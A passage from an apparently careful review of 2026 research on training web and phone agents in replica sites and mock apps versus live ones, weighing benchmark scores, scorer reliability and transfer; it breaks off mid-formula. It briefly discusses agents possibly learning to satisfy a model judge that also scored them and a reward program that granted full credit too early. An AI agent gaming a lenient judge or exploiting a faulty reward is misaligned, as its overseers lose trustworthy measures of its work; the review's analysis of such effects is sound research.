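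| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena (226 tasks) | WebHarbor test (306 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| Starting agent, 412 demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Then trained on live websites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| Then trained on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| Scorer | Model judge | Model judge | Program checks | Program checks |

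Even on live websites, the agent trained on replicas did at least as well as the one trained on live websites. Its lead of 3.4 points on Online-Mind2Web could be due to chance. Its lead of 7.1 points on WebVoyager is larger than chance would usually produce, but the scores in the first three rows of both live columns come from earlier tests by Yang and colleagues, and the sites kept changing between those tests and the later ones.

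The benchmarks differ in how well they test performance on unseen sites. WebHarbor held all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training, but the starting agent may already have seen some of them because the 412 demonstrations came from a task collection called PAE-WebVoyager. The 123 training replicas all copy sites from Online-Mind2Web's list, and WebHarbor excluded only that benchmark's original tasks. Online-Mind2Web therefore mostly tested new tasks on sites whose copies the agent had practised on.

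Practising on copies of the test sites doesn't seem to have given the agent a special advantage. Training on copies of websites raised the agent's score by 21.0 points on WebVoyager, where it had no copies of the test sites, and by 23.4 points on Online-Mind2Web, where it had copies of most of them.

The results in the last two columns, which programs checked, are more troubling. Training on replicas added 2.7 points on WebArena, or six tasks, and 0.9 points on the team's own replica test. Training on live websites made the agent worse on both tests. The difference between gains of over 20 points with a model judge and one to three points with program checks needs explaining.

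The agents may have learned to satisfy the judge, since GPT-4.1 both supplied the training reward and scored the WebVoyager runs. On the WebHarbor test, a separate model judge scored the replica-trained agent at 41.5%, while the programs scored it at 30.0%. The two agreed less often on this agent than on any other 4-billion-parameter agent. However, the gain was just as large on Online-Mind2Web, which was judged by a different model, o4-mini.

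The other possibility is that the tests contain different kinds of tasks. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks on which all three trained agents had valid runs, 128 only involve looking up information, whereas many tasks in WebArena and the replica test involve changing an account or a database. On those 128 tasks, training on replicas raised the score by 15.1 points over the starting agent. This is the best-matched figure for the gain on live websites, and it is well below 23.4.

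WebHarbor reports that its agent's largest advantages over the live-trained agent were in logins, transactions and other operations that change stored data. However, the live-trained agent scored lower after training than before, and on WebArena that decline accounts for about two-thirds of the 8.4-point lead.

Every task in the replicas also came with a program check. The team recorded the results of these checks during training but left them out of the reward, to keep the comparison with the live-trained agent fair. Whether training on the checks would have raised the numbers in the last two columns is an open question that would be easy to test.

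### WebAnything: from an address to a working copy

WebHarbor's reviewers are the expensive part of its method. Xie and colleagues try to do without them in WebAnything, which starts from a web address. One model explores the site, saving page structure, images and fonts, along with the screen before and after each action, and then writes a local copy. A second model, working separately, compares the copy with the saved evidence. If the evidence shows how a page should behave and the copy behaves differently, the first model gets a repair request. If the evidence doesn't show this, the system checks the real site again. The second model caught faults that the first model's own tests had missed.

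The pipeline has produced 244 sites. Recorded model costs average $2.63 per site, excluding some unpriced calls and the cost of running browsers. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 5,856 trajectories from these sites, using only supervised learning.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| REAL (91 tasks on replicas of real sites) | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| Odysseys-Easy (44 long web tasks, share of conditions met) | 19.7% | 26.0% |
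| WebArena-Verified, overall | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Tasks that change data | 10.5% | 42.0% |
| Tasks that navigate to a page | 22.2% | 40.7% |
| Tasks that retrieve information | 20.8% | 12.0% |

On REAL, the trained model solved 15 tasks that the base model failed, and failed 6 that the base model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. On Odysseys-Easy, the number of fully completed tasks rose from two to four. The gain on WebArena-Verified is by far the best supported of the three. It is large on tasks that change data, where WebHarbor's program-checked gains were small.

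The drop on information tasks may be due to answer formatting. Rescoring the trained model's answers without regard to the required format raised its passes from 39 to 105 out of 325. The untrained model's answers were not rescored this way, so it is unclear whether training improved the ability to find information.

Of the three benchmarks, only Odysseys tests the agent on real sites rather than stand-ins. The team also copied some of the Odysseys sites, including Amazon and YouTube.

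Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on similar amounts of data from three projects and tested it on 189 tasks from the full Odysseys set. The model met 10.4% of the conditions after training on WebAnything data, 6.9% after WebHarbor data and 6.4% after VeriEnv data, but the three versions together completed only one task in full. The comparison doesn't include the model without fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether any of the three datasets helped. The VeriEnv data also came from only five sites.

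Their direct inspection of the copies is more informative. Three people who did not know which copy was which compared 14 pages from five sites. They judged that WebAnything's copy looked more like the original than WebHarbor's on 12 pages and called the other two ties. In tests of whether the sites worked, however, WebHarbor passed 23 of 30 and WebAnything passed 19.

### What the copies leave out

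Live websites change, and Yang and colleagues report that their training system also had to handle pop-ups, redirects, bot detection, blocked access and network failures. None of the replica projects added such disturbances to its sites one at a time and measured the effect on a live test, as researchers have done for phone apps, so the evidence on how they affect agents trained on replicas is indirect.

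WebHarbor measures the gap between copied and live sites most directly, by running four agents on WebVoyager's live sites and on its own copies of them. All four scored higher on the copies, by 4.4 to 18.8 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The gap reflects both real difficulty for the agents and faults in the benchmark, since 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date because the live sites had changed.

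Bot checks matter most in practice, but the reported scores leave them out. In the WebHarbor team's tests, they blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, and the team dropped those runs. Counting every blocked task as a failure would lower a score of 70.4% on the rest to about 44% overall, though a person's own browser may meet fewer checks than a research server does. Dropping the runs also weakens the comparison between live and replica training, because it removes the cases where practice on websites that hinder agents might have helped. The live-trained agent may have had little of that practice, however, since Yang and colleagues filtered out tasks from unstable sites before training.

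Kar and colleagues show their agent getting past pop-up banners on one generated site that they designed to be cluttered, but they don't measure how well it handles pop-ups. In *AndroidReality*, similar interruptions on phones lowered some agents' scores by as much as 30 points, so this omission could be serious.

Local copies of websites respond quickly, which speeds up training but may not teach agents to wait for slow pages. On Weblica's local sites, a new screenshot arrives 50 to 150 milliseconds after an action, compared with about 1.5 seconds before, and this cut training time by roughly a third. Nobody has checked whether agents trained only on such fast pages click too soon on the live web.

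Redesigns are a different problem, because a replica is accurate only for the day it was captured. Xie and colleagues say they have not evaluated how their copies hold up as the originals change. A library of copies made on different dates would show an agent several versions of the same site, but none of the four projects built one.

Of the features that copied websites leave out, personal accounts are the only one that a project has both added and tested. WebArena normally logs the agent in before it starts. WebHarbor turned this off for 226 tasks and put the user name and password in the instruction. The score of WebHarbor's agent fell from 28.8% to 26.1%, or about six tasks, compared with 11 tasks for the starting agent and eight for the agent trained on live websites. These differences are in the expected direction but too small to be conclusive. The accounts are also simple, with a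 password and a short invented history. Copies like these give no practice with codes sent to a user's phone or with accounts that hold ten years of orders.

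## GUI-GENESIS: rebuilt WeChat mini-apps against the live ones

WebHarbor's comparison of copied and live websites relied partly on scores from earlier tests. In February 2026, a team from Peking University and Tencent made the same kind of comparison on phone apps, using a system called GUI-GENESIS. They trained the same agent with the same algorithm on either live apps or rebuilt copies, and people scored both versions on live apps.

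GUI-GENESIS rebuilt WeChat mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app. People use them to order food, book rides or check the weather. Training agents on the live versions means renting phones in the cloud, waiting for each page to load and relying on a model to judge the results.

### One task, one app

GUI-GENESIS builds a separate web app for every task. It starts from a trace, the screenshots from an attempt at the task in the real mini-app, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The coding model is told that the trace may be wrong and that it should use the screenshots mainly as a guide to style, such as colours, fonts and icons. If the screenshots show a shop when the task is about the weather, the task takes priority.

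A language model turns the task and trace into a detailed specification, and a coding model that can read images writes the app file by file. The finished app is a small Python server with pages the size of a phone screen. Search boxes must accept any text, and lists must include three to five plausible wrong options. An app for checking the weather in Lvliang, for example, also lists Taiyuan, Datong and several other cities.

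The coding model writes little beyond what the task needs. *MobileGym* notes that each of these environments covers a single task trajectory, whereas larger mock-app suites support many tasks in one app.

### The reward inside the app

After each significant action, the server also writes a score between 0 and 1 to its log, which the training program can read but the agent can't. Opening the app earns nothing, and the score is spread over the important steps.

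Suppose the task is to order a burger without onions, and the program gives 0.3 for opening the burger's page, 0.6 for removing the onions and 1.0 for reaching the order confirmation with an onion-free burger in the stored order. An agent that forgets to remove the onions could still reach a confirmation page that reads "1 burger, order placed". A model judge given that page might pass the agent, but the program would find the onions in the stored order and keep the score at 0.3.

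GUI-GENESIS reports a real case of this kind in a ride-hailing app, where the agent booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops. The model judge missed the mistake, but the program caught it.

Programs written by a model can also have faults. The specification for the Lvliang weather task set a reward of 0.3 for finding the city, 0.6 for opening its page and 1.0 for bringing up tomorrow's forecast. The finished code gave the full 1.0 as soon as the agent opened the city's page, on the assumption that tomorrow's weather would be visible there. If it wasn't, the agent received full reward without bringing up the forecast.

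### The apps that failed their tests

The coding model also writes a test script for each app, which opens the app in a browser, carries out steps of the task and reports an error if a step fails. The model then rereads its own code and judges, yes or no, whether the app works and the reward follows the specification. If an app fails, the system tries again, up to five times.

The team built 1,118 apps this way, 969 for training and 149 for testing, at a total cost of $302. About half passed within two attempts, but 17.35%, or roughly 194 apps, never passed. The team kept the last version of each failed app so that the agent trained on the copies would have the same tasks as the one trained on the live apps.

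That keeps the comparison fair, but about one in six training apps may be broken. The team trained with GRPO, under which the agent learns little from a task when every attempt fails, so a dead button does limited harm. Rewarding the wrong action is worse because the agent learns a mistake. Some of the 194 apps may still work, since the test script can be wrong.

### Four agents on 149 live tasks

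GUI-GENESIS compared four agents. The base agent had no reinforcement learning. A second trained on the live mini-apps, with a model judge supplying the reward. The other two trained only in the copies, one with rewards from a model judge and the other with rewards from programs inside the copies. All four then attempted 149 tasks in live mini-apps, and people decided whether each attempt had succeeded. This tested zero-shot transfer for the two agents trained in the copies.

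| Training | Reward from | Success on live apps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base agent) | – | 36.91% | 55 |
| Live mini-apps | Model judge | 40.94% | 61 |
| Copies | Model judge | 41.61% | 62 |
| Copies | Program checks | 42.28% | 63 |

The paper's headline gains of 14.54% over the base agent and 3.27% over live training are relative. They equal 5.4 percentage points (eight tasks) and 1.3 percentage points (two tasks).

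A lead of two tasks is no evidence that the copies were better. By the usual standard-error formula, two separate runs on 149 tasks have to differ by about 17 tasks before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The agents attempted the same tasks, but comparing them task by task doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the agent trained on the copies solved everything the live-trained agent solved and two tasks more, both extra tasks would go to the same agent half the time if the two were equally good.

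GUI-GENESIS attributes the lead to noise in live training, where slow networks, unstable apps and judging errors disturb learning. It also concludes that the copies look realistic enough, because the agent trained in them with a model judge beat the live-trained agent, and that program checks give a better signal than a judge. Each of these two conclusions rests on one task.

Even the gain of eight tasks over the base agent is uncertain. It could come from solving 14 tasks that the base agent failed and failing 6 that it solved, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

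The experiment doesn't show that training in the copies is as good as training on live apps. If the runs are treated as separate, the copies could be anywhere from about 10 points worse to 12 points better. *UI-Oceanus* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, also used 149 live mini-program tasks scored by people. In that study, reinforcement learning on about 1,000 live instructions added 11 completed tasks for one agent (from 48 to 59) and 8 for another (from 58 to 66). In the GUI-GENESIS experiment, live training added 6 tasks and training in the copies added 7 or 8. So the copies improved agents about as much as live training usually does, at least for agents of this strength.

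The two agents in *UI-Oceanus* differed only in their earlier training. One had first learned to predict what follows an action, from millions of recorded steps in live mini-programs, and it completed seven more tasks than the other. That difference is also within chance for a single comparison, but it is larger than the difference between live apps and copies.

### Scores inside the copies

The team also ran all four agents in the 149 test copies, which GUI-GENESIS had built from the same instructions as the live test. The program in each app and a model judge both scored these runs, and the program's score had to be exactly 1.0.

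| Training | Live apps, people | Copies, program check | Copies, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base agent) | 36.91% | 38.93% | 63.76% |
| Live mini-apps | 40.94% | 44.30% | 63.76% |
| Copies, model judge | 41.61% | 47.65% | 69.80% |
| Copies, program checks | 42.28% | 48.99% | 71.81% |

For the best agent, the sim-to-real gap is 6.7 points when the programs score the copies and 29.5 points when the judge does, so most of the larger gap comes from the change of scorer.

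The judge passed 107 of this agent's runs and the programs passed 73. GUI-GENESIS concludes that model judges often pass unfinished tasks, and that the programs are closer to human judgment because their pass rate, 48.99%, is close to the people's 42.28%. But the people scored different runs in different apps, so the two rates could be close by chance. Having people score the runs in the copies too would test the claim directly.

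Other evidence suggests that the judge was unusually lenient or the programs too strict. In *MobileGym*, people reviewed 118 runs on a physical phone and found that a model judge had wrongly passed 8 and wrongly failed 4, which would inflate a success rate by only about 3 points. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers agents that use both graphical interfaces and the command line, reports 97% agreement between its judge and people. People also checked 480 accepted runs and found no outright failures.

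Program checks err in the other direction. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed a desktop benchmark's scripts and found no false passes, but agreed that the scripts had wrongly failed 34 runs. In one, the agent had changed the browser's language to Korean with a shell command instead of through the menus.

Three features of GUI-GENESIS could have made its programs strict. A run that earned 0.9 counted as a failure. A model wrote the checks to match the steps it predicted. Some apps also never passed their tests, and if these were spread evenly, they made up about 26 of the 149 test copies. Some of those copies may have made a full score impossible, which the judge could not have detected.

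The training results suggest that a lenient judge is less harmful than it sounds. The agent trained with the judge completed only one fewer live task than the agent trained with program checks, even though GRPO can reward attempts that the judge wrongly passes. For example, if an agent succeeds in 5 of 12 attempts at a task and the judge wrongly passes 3 more, those 3 get an advantage of +0.71, while a correct program check would have given them −0.85.

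One possible reason is that the runs the judge wrongly passes are usually almost right. The team looked up the programs' scores for 1,000 final states that the judge had passed, and more than three-quarters were above 0.8. Of 1,000 states that the judge had failed, three-quarters scored 0.6 or below.

When the programs did the scoring, training in the copies with program checks helped the agent complete 15 more tasks in the copies and 8 more on the live apps, so about half of the gain carried over. In the *MobileGym* phone test, 95% of the gain carried over, but the trained agent had already learned to do most of that test's 59 tasks reliably in the simulator. Both GUI-GENESIS gains are small enough that the true share carried over could be much higher or lower.

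### What the copies save

Training is faster on the copies. A tap takes an average of 4.81 seconds in a live mini-app and 0.42 seconds in a copy, including the wait for the next screen. A whole attempt speeds up by much less, from 13.6 minutes to 6.1, because the agent's model takes just as long to choose its actions in either place.

| | Live mini-apps | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Time per interaction | 4.81 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
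| Time per attempt | 13.6 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Phone rental | $0.17 per minute | None |
| Scoring one attempt | $0.005 (model judge) | None (program check) |
| One pass over 1,000 tasks, 12 attempts each | More than $28,000 | Close to zero |

Nearly all of the $28,000 is phone rental. An attempt takes 13.6 minutes at $0.17 a minute, or $2.32 in rent, which comes to about $27,800 for 12,000 attempts. The judge adds $60. A team that kept the judge and dropped the phones would save almost as much as one that dropped both, so the reason to use program checks has to be accuracy. The table leaves out the cost of the computers that run the agent in both settings and the $302 spent on building the apps, so the copies aren't quite free.

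The copies have a strong cost advantage, even if they train the agent slightly less well. The money for a single pass over the live apps would have paid for about 100,000 more copies at 27 cents each, though it is unclear whether they would have helped.

### Testing the shortcuts

GUI-GENESIS saves money by giving each app only a few records and only the functions its task needs. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these two shortcuts separately in MobileGym, whose mock apps are complete enough that records or functions can be removed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each reduced version and tested every agent in the full apps, on 155 task templates with three random seeds.

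| Training environment | Successes out of 465 |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 180 |
| Full apps | 240 |
| No unneeded records in the filtered lists | 223 |
| At most two unneeded records per list | 231 |
| Unneeded functions removed | 261 |
| Full apps, but reward for only one route | 191 |

Training on shorter lists seems to have hurt the agent's performance a little. The loss came on templates it had practised, where it first saw full-length lists in the test. The drop of 9 to 17 successes could be due to chance, although scores for the versions the team ran most carefully varied by only about a point between seeds.

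Removing unneeded functions, such as the stopwatch in a task about alarms, seems to have helped. The gain came entirely from tasks in apps that the researchers hadn't changed. They attribute it to the training algorithm, which gives every step in an attempt the same advantage value, so a twelve-step success influences the agent four times as much as a three-step one. In the full apps, more of the long attempts were successes in which the agent had gone through functions the task didn't need, and rewarding them taught it habits that led to loops elsewhere. When the researchers gave every attempt on those tasks equal weight, the benefit of the stripped-down apps almost disappeared.

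The clearest result is that the agent lost 49 successes out of 465 when only one expected route earned a reward, which is too many to put down to chance. In one group of eight attempts at deleting an alarm, seven succeeded, but only one took the expected route. That attempt got an advantage of +2.48, while the other six successes got −0.35, the same as the failure.

This matters for GUI-GENESIS because its programs award points for steps that a model specified in advance. Some programs accept alternatives (the weather app gives the same credit for typing the city's name as for choosing it from a list), but nobody has counted how many valid routes the others fail to credit. An app built for one task may also lack the other routes. Wang, Wang and colleagues left every route open and changed only the reward, so their results don't show whether missing routes do the same damage.

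### Unseen tasks, familiar kinds of app

The 149 test tasks were new to the agents, but the mini-apps may not have been, because GUI-GENESIS appears to have held out tasks rather than apps, judging by its description of the test. For example, an agent may have trained in a copy of a ride-hailing app and then been tested on a new journey in the same live app. The result is therefore evidence of transfer from copies to live apps, but only weak evidence about unseen apps. The dataset is proprietary, so other researchers can't check which apps appear in both training and testing or rerun the comparison with more tasks.

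The tasks were also short. Successful attempts looked similar in length in the live apps and the copies, with an average of about 5.6 different screens in the copies. But the comparison left out attempts of more than 20 steps, and GUI-GENESIS notes that live tasks sometimes ran longer because of pop-ups and loading screens.

The team also trained agents on 240, 480 and all 969 of the copies. Scores from both the programs and the judge rose each time, and the team expects that generating more apps will keep raising them. But they measured this trend only in the 149 test copies, not on live apps, and three unrelated scores would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. Since each app holds one task, the results also don't separate the effect of more apps from the effect of more practice tasks, the same problem as with *InfiniteWeb* and VeriEnv. Running the 240-app and 480-app agents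 on the live test would show whether scores rise there too, and people would have to score about 300 more attempts.

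## PhoneWorld, Trace2World and OpenMobile-2: training on mock phone apps

Each GUI-GENESIS app supported a single task. In 2026, three other teams built mock phone apps that each support many tasks, and tested whether skills learned in them carry over to real apps. The teams mostly copied popular consumer apps for shopping, messaging and travel. Unlike predicted screens, the copies are programs that store their state.

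### How PhoneWorld builds an app

*PhoneWorld* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, released by Tencent in May 2026, for turning recordings of people using a real app normally into a running Android copy of it. Claude Code looks through the screenshots and lists 25 to 30 types of page, and a small vision-language model then labels each screenshot with its type. Counting the labels shows which pages people visit most and which page usually follows which. For Douban, a Chinese site for film and book reviews, the home feed had 419 recorded visits and the film page 285, so both were among the pages to build first. The system builds rare pages only if a task needs them.

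For each page type, a vision-language model uses two or three screenshots to write a specification of the layout, the colours, the controls and where each control leads. A coding agent writes the app, compiles it and fixes the errors. People then compare the copy with the real app side by side and send back a list of faults, usually once or twice per app.

Each app stores its fixed content, such as films or products, separately from a small database that records what the user does. The system restores this database to reset the app, and can also use it to check tasks easily. For example, one task in the copy of QQ, a messaging app, is to search for "Project Group" and tap Favorite. The checking program looks in the table of saved items for a row with the type "group" and the number 4, so a tap that changes the star on the screen but saves nothing doesn't count. For tasks that ask a question,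 the program looks for the expected values in the agent's answer.

The team built 34 apps this way and generated 7,936 tasks for them. Agents' successful attempts supplied 3,354 trajectories with 36,193 steps for training.

### What the copies preserve

To measure how much of the real apps survived, Tang, Liu and colleagues audited four copies: Douban, the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the food-delivery service Meituan Waimai. They gave each type of page p a level ℓ(p):

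- 0 if the page is missing,
- 1 if the copy displays some version of it,
- 2 if the agent can also reach the page and do something useful there,
- 3 if the page's main action also changes the stored state as it should.

The coverage at level k is

PC(k) = 100 · Σ n(p) · 1[ℓ(p) ≥ k] / Σ n(p),

where n(p) is the number of times people visited that type of page in the recordings. Suppose people made 60 visits to a feed at level 3, 30 to a film page at level 2 and 10 to a ticket page that is missing. Coverage is then 90% at levels 1 and 2, and 60% at level 3.

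Across 6,442 recorded visits in the four apps, the copies could display the page for 97.7%, let an agent reach and use it for 92.4%, and reproduce its main action for 73.0%. In the weakest app, they could reproduce the main action for only 51.0%. The copies supported 73.7% of the most common moves from one page to another, and 59.7% of all moves that people had made at least twice.

When a person opened a page in the real app, its main action was missing from PhoneWorld's copy about a quarter of the time. This does less harm than the broken shops in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, because PhoneWorld's task generator uses the app's content, database and page specifications to create only tasks the copy supports. But an agent that tries an unsupported button during training still learns that the button does nothing. The team also graded its own apps and checked the links by reading the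 code instead of running it.

### Replacing AndroidWorld data with mock data

Tang, Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 36,193 steps from three mixtures. They tested the agents on PhoneWorld's own 120 tasks and AndroidWorld's 116. They also scored single steps against recordings, using AndroidControl and a Tencent benchmark recorded on real phones.

| Training data | PhoneWorld | AndroidWorld | Tencent recordings | AndroidControl |
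|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | about 46% | 27.8% | 57.9% |
| 36,000 AndroidWorld steps | 12.5% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 53.7% |
| 26,000 AndroidWorld, 10,000 PhoneWorld | 65.0% | 71.6% | 33.2% | 59.7% |
| 36,000 PhoneWorld steps | 73.3% | 46.6% | 33.2% | 59.3% |

(The top row comes from a separate experiment on data volume. Its last point matches the agent trained only on PhoneWorld, so its starting point should be the untrained model.)

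Replacing 10,000 AndroidWorld steps with PhoneWorld steps added 52.5 points (63 tasks) on PhoneWorld and 14.7 points (17 tasks) on AndroidWorld. The AndroidWorld gain is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also surprising, because the agent saw fewer AndroidWorld examples.

The agent trained only on PhoneWorld's synthetic data scored highest in the mock apps, but on AndroidWorld it scored the same as the untrained model, and adding more PhoneWorld data made no difference. It did improve by 5.4 points on the Tencent recordings and slightly on AndroidControl.

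The table also shows that training on AndroidWorld data alone lowered scores on other tests, from 27.8% to 15.5% on the Tencent recordings. The mixture's reported gain of 17.7 points on this test is measured from that lower score, so about 70% of it only recovers the earlier loss. The same holds for the gain of 6 points on AndroidControl. The AndroidWorld steps may have taught the agent habits that suited a few apps, and the variety of the mock apps may have kept it from relying on them. A mixture with 10,000 steps from other real apps would test this, since any varied data might have the same effect.

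App variety seems to matter. With the PhoneWorld share fixed at 10,000 steps, drawing those steps from 34 apps instead of 5 raised the score from 61.2% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld and from 14.9% to 33.2% on the Tencent recordings. The AndroidWorld difference is 12 tasks, which, taken alone, could be due to chance.

### Mock apps alongside real phones

An overlapping team used the same mock apps for reinforcement learning. In *PhoneBuddy*, Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 950,000 steps from both real and mock apps. They then gave two copies of it 50 rounds of reinforcement learning each. One copy practised only in real apps on physical phones, and the other made half of its attempts in PhoneWorld. In real apps, a model judge set the reward by checking each attempt against a list of requirements. In PhoneWorld, program checks set it. People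 then scored the fine-tuned model and both copies on 150 tasks on real phones.

| Tasks | Fine-tuned only | Then real apps | Then real and mock apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single app (50) | 34% | 54% | 62% |
| Across several apps (50) | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| WeChat mini-apps (50) | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| All 150 on real phones | 36.7% | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| AndroidWorld | 60.3% | 77.2% | 83.2% |

The agent trained on both mock and real apps completed 68 of the 150 tasks, and the one trained only on real apps completed 61. As in the GUI-GENESIS test, which was almost the same size, a lead this small could easily be chance, so *PhoneWorld*'s conclusion that mock apps strengthen training on real ones is too firm. The result is still useful in practice, because the agent trained on both kinds of app did no worse with half as many attempts on physical phones, which are the slow and expensive part of training.

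Neither agent improved on tasks that span several apps. Tang, Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because PhoneWorld's tasks mostly stay inside one app, but practice on real phones didn't help with multi-app tasks either. They did not train an agent by reinforcement learning in the mock apps alone, so the experiment can't show whether mock apps could replace real phones entirely.

### Trace2World: settling the rules before writing the code

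A recording shows only one path through an app, so a coding agent has to guess the rest. If one recording opens on a home page for Xi'an and another on a home page for Beijing, for example, the app might have two pages or one page with a city setting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trace2World* that such guesses are the main reason mock apps behave wrongly. Their example comes from Meituan, a Chinese app for deliveries and local services. In the real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation page and changes nothing yet. In a copy they built by PhoneWorld's method, the same tap switched the setting off at once. A program that checks only the final setting would miss this error, and an agent trained in the copy would never practise the confirmation.

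Trace2World, released in October 2026 by researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba, therefore works out an app's rules before writing code. It compares all recordings of the app to decide which screens are the same page with different settings. Then it lists the actions, each with a condition and an effect, as in AutoWebWorld's state machines. A model invents the rules in AutoWebWorld, but Trace2World must link each rule to the recorded steps that support it. When two recordings show the same tap with different results, the system looks for a setting that explains the difference and makes it a condition. If it finds none, the button stays visible in the copy but does nothing.

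A model then writes the app as web pages for a phone-sized browser. The system replays every recording in the copy, and a separate checker compares each step with the original. A repair agent may fix the code but not change the rules. Of the 1,570 recordings from 50 apps, 74.6% replayed correctly at the first attempt and the rest within three rounds of repair. Each app took an estimated 3.6 hours to build. Each additional agent needs about 218 megabytes of memory, compared with roughly 4.5 gigabytes for AndroidWorld's emulated phone.

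Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared their app copies with copies they built by other methods, using 200 recorded workflows in ten apps. A workflow passed only if the copy reached the right end point, showed the right pages and data, kept its settings, and produced the right effects and final result. Trace2World's copies passed 91.1% of the workflows, copies in the style of GUI-GENESIS 59.8%, and copies in the style of PhoneWorld 22.4%. A model did the scoring, and its verdicts matched people's 90.2% of the time.

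The PhoneWorld figure is hard to compare with that project's own 73.0%, because one wrong step here fails a whole workflow, while the PhoneWorld audit graded pages one at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also had to reimplement the method from its description, with a model in place of the human reviewers. The 200 workflows were among the recordings that Trace2World had replayed to check and repair its copies, so its 91.1% measures how well it reproduces paths it has seen.

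### What agents learned in Trace2World's apps

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on 2,048 tasks in 40 of the apps, without practice on real apps or prior supervised fine-tuning. All scores are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark (1,044 tasks) | 40.9% | 61.1% |
| Part of it in ten unseen apps (176 tasks) | 39.2% | 52.8% |
| MobileGym (256 tasks in other mock apps) | 9.0% | 25.2% |
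| MobileWorld (117 tasks) | 18.5% | 27.4% |
| AndroidWorld (116 tasks) | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| AndroidDaily (235 tasks in live apps, model judge) | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Physical phones (100 tasks) | 42.3% | 58.7% |

The agent improved on every outside benchmark, with gains ranging from 5.4 points on AndroidWorld to 16.2 on MobileGym. The three training runs' overall scores on these benchmarks differed by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. The gain in the ten unseen apps is encouraging too, although those apps were also copies that Trace2World built in the same way.

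The team tested the agent on the same 100 tasks on physical phones and in the copies, with the same starting points and step limits. Training raised success in the copies from 46.3% to 65.0%, a gain of 18.7 points. Success on the phones rose by 16.3 points, so 87.5% of the gain carried over, compared with about half in GUI-GENESIS. The agent had trained in copies of all the apps tested, and the team left out anything irreversible, such as a completed payment. Half of the tasks were familiar kinds with only the names and values changed. On the phones, success on these rose from 54.0% to 73.3%, and success on new kinds of task rose from 30.7% to 44.0%.

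Another experiment gives the best evidence so far that a copy's accuracy affects what transfers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the apps by the same process, but used the system's own tests instead of the recordings to decide when an app was finished. These copies passed 79.1% of the 200 workflows. The team then trained agents on the same 1,280 tasks in both sets of apps.

| How the system checked its copies | Gain in the copies | Gain on phones |
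|---|---|---|
| Against its own tests | 17.7 points | 9.7 points |
| Against the recordings | 16.7 points | 15.7 points |

The agent trained in the less accurate copies gained slightly more inside them but much less on the phones, so its training scores would not have shown the problem. On 18.3% of the tasks, it succeeded in the copy but failed on the phone, compared with 10.0% for the agent trained in the more accurate copies. The difference on the phones was six tasks in a hundred, which varied little between training runs but is based on only 20 apps.

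After those 1,280 tasks, the agent trained on 768 harder ones, which a model wrote after seeing where the agent was failing. These raised its score on the team's own benchmark from 48.7% to 61.1%, and on AndroidDaily's live apps from 51.9% to 58.3%. On the 100 phone tasks, the total gain rose only from 15.7 to 16.3 points. Only 20 of those tasks were of the harder kind, so the phone test may have been too easy to show the improvement.

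### OpenMobile-2: mock apps and emulated phones together

OpenMobile built its training data in 20 apps on an emulated phone. Its successor, *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), was released in October and uses 62 apps on emulated phones and 63 mock apps. Of the mock apps, 35 are new copies of commercial products such as Taobao and Ctrip, and the other 28 come from MobileGym. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out generated tasks in both kinds of app, and the team kept the 11,643 successful trajectories. About two-thirds came from the emulated phones.

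The team fine-tuned two models on these trajectories, then trained them further using reinforcement learning in the mock apps only. They tested the models on physical phones with the hardest level of SPA-Bench, a set of tasks in commercial apps.

| Test | 9B, before | 9B, after | 27B, before | 27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own mock apps (215 tasks) | 9.3% | 40.5% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
| AndroidWorld | 54.3% | 74.0% | 67.1% | 79.9% |
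| MobileWorld | 12.8% | 38.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| SPA-Bench, physical phones | 25.5% | 48.9% | 31.9% | 59.6% |

The SPA-Bench scores are all consistent with a test of 47 tasks. That would mean the larger model went from 15 successes to 28 and the smaller one from 12 to 23. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain, even on a test this small.

It is unclear how much the mock apps contributed, because both models in the table learned from a mixture of mock apps and emulated phones, and the team reports no agent fine-tuned on the mock apps alone. Only the reinforcement learning stage used mock apps exclusively, and it brought little improvement outside them. On AndroidWorld, the smaller model went from 73.3% to 74.0% and the larger one from 80.8% to 79.9%. On the physical phones, the smaller model stayed at 48.9% and the larger one completed one more task, which Yan and colleagues describe as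 a sign of improved transfer.

The reward may be part of the reason. Some of the mock apps offer tools, which are commands such as "add this item to the cart" that the agent can call instead of tapping through the screens. Each attempt earned

r = v · m · ℓ − 0.2 · n − 0.2 · f,

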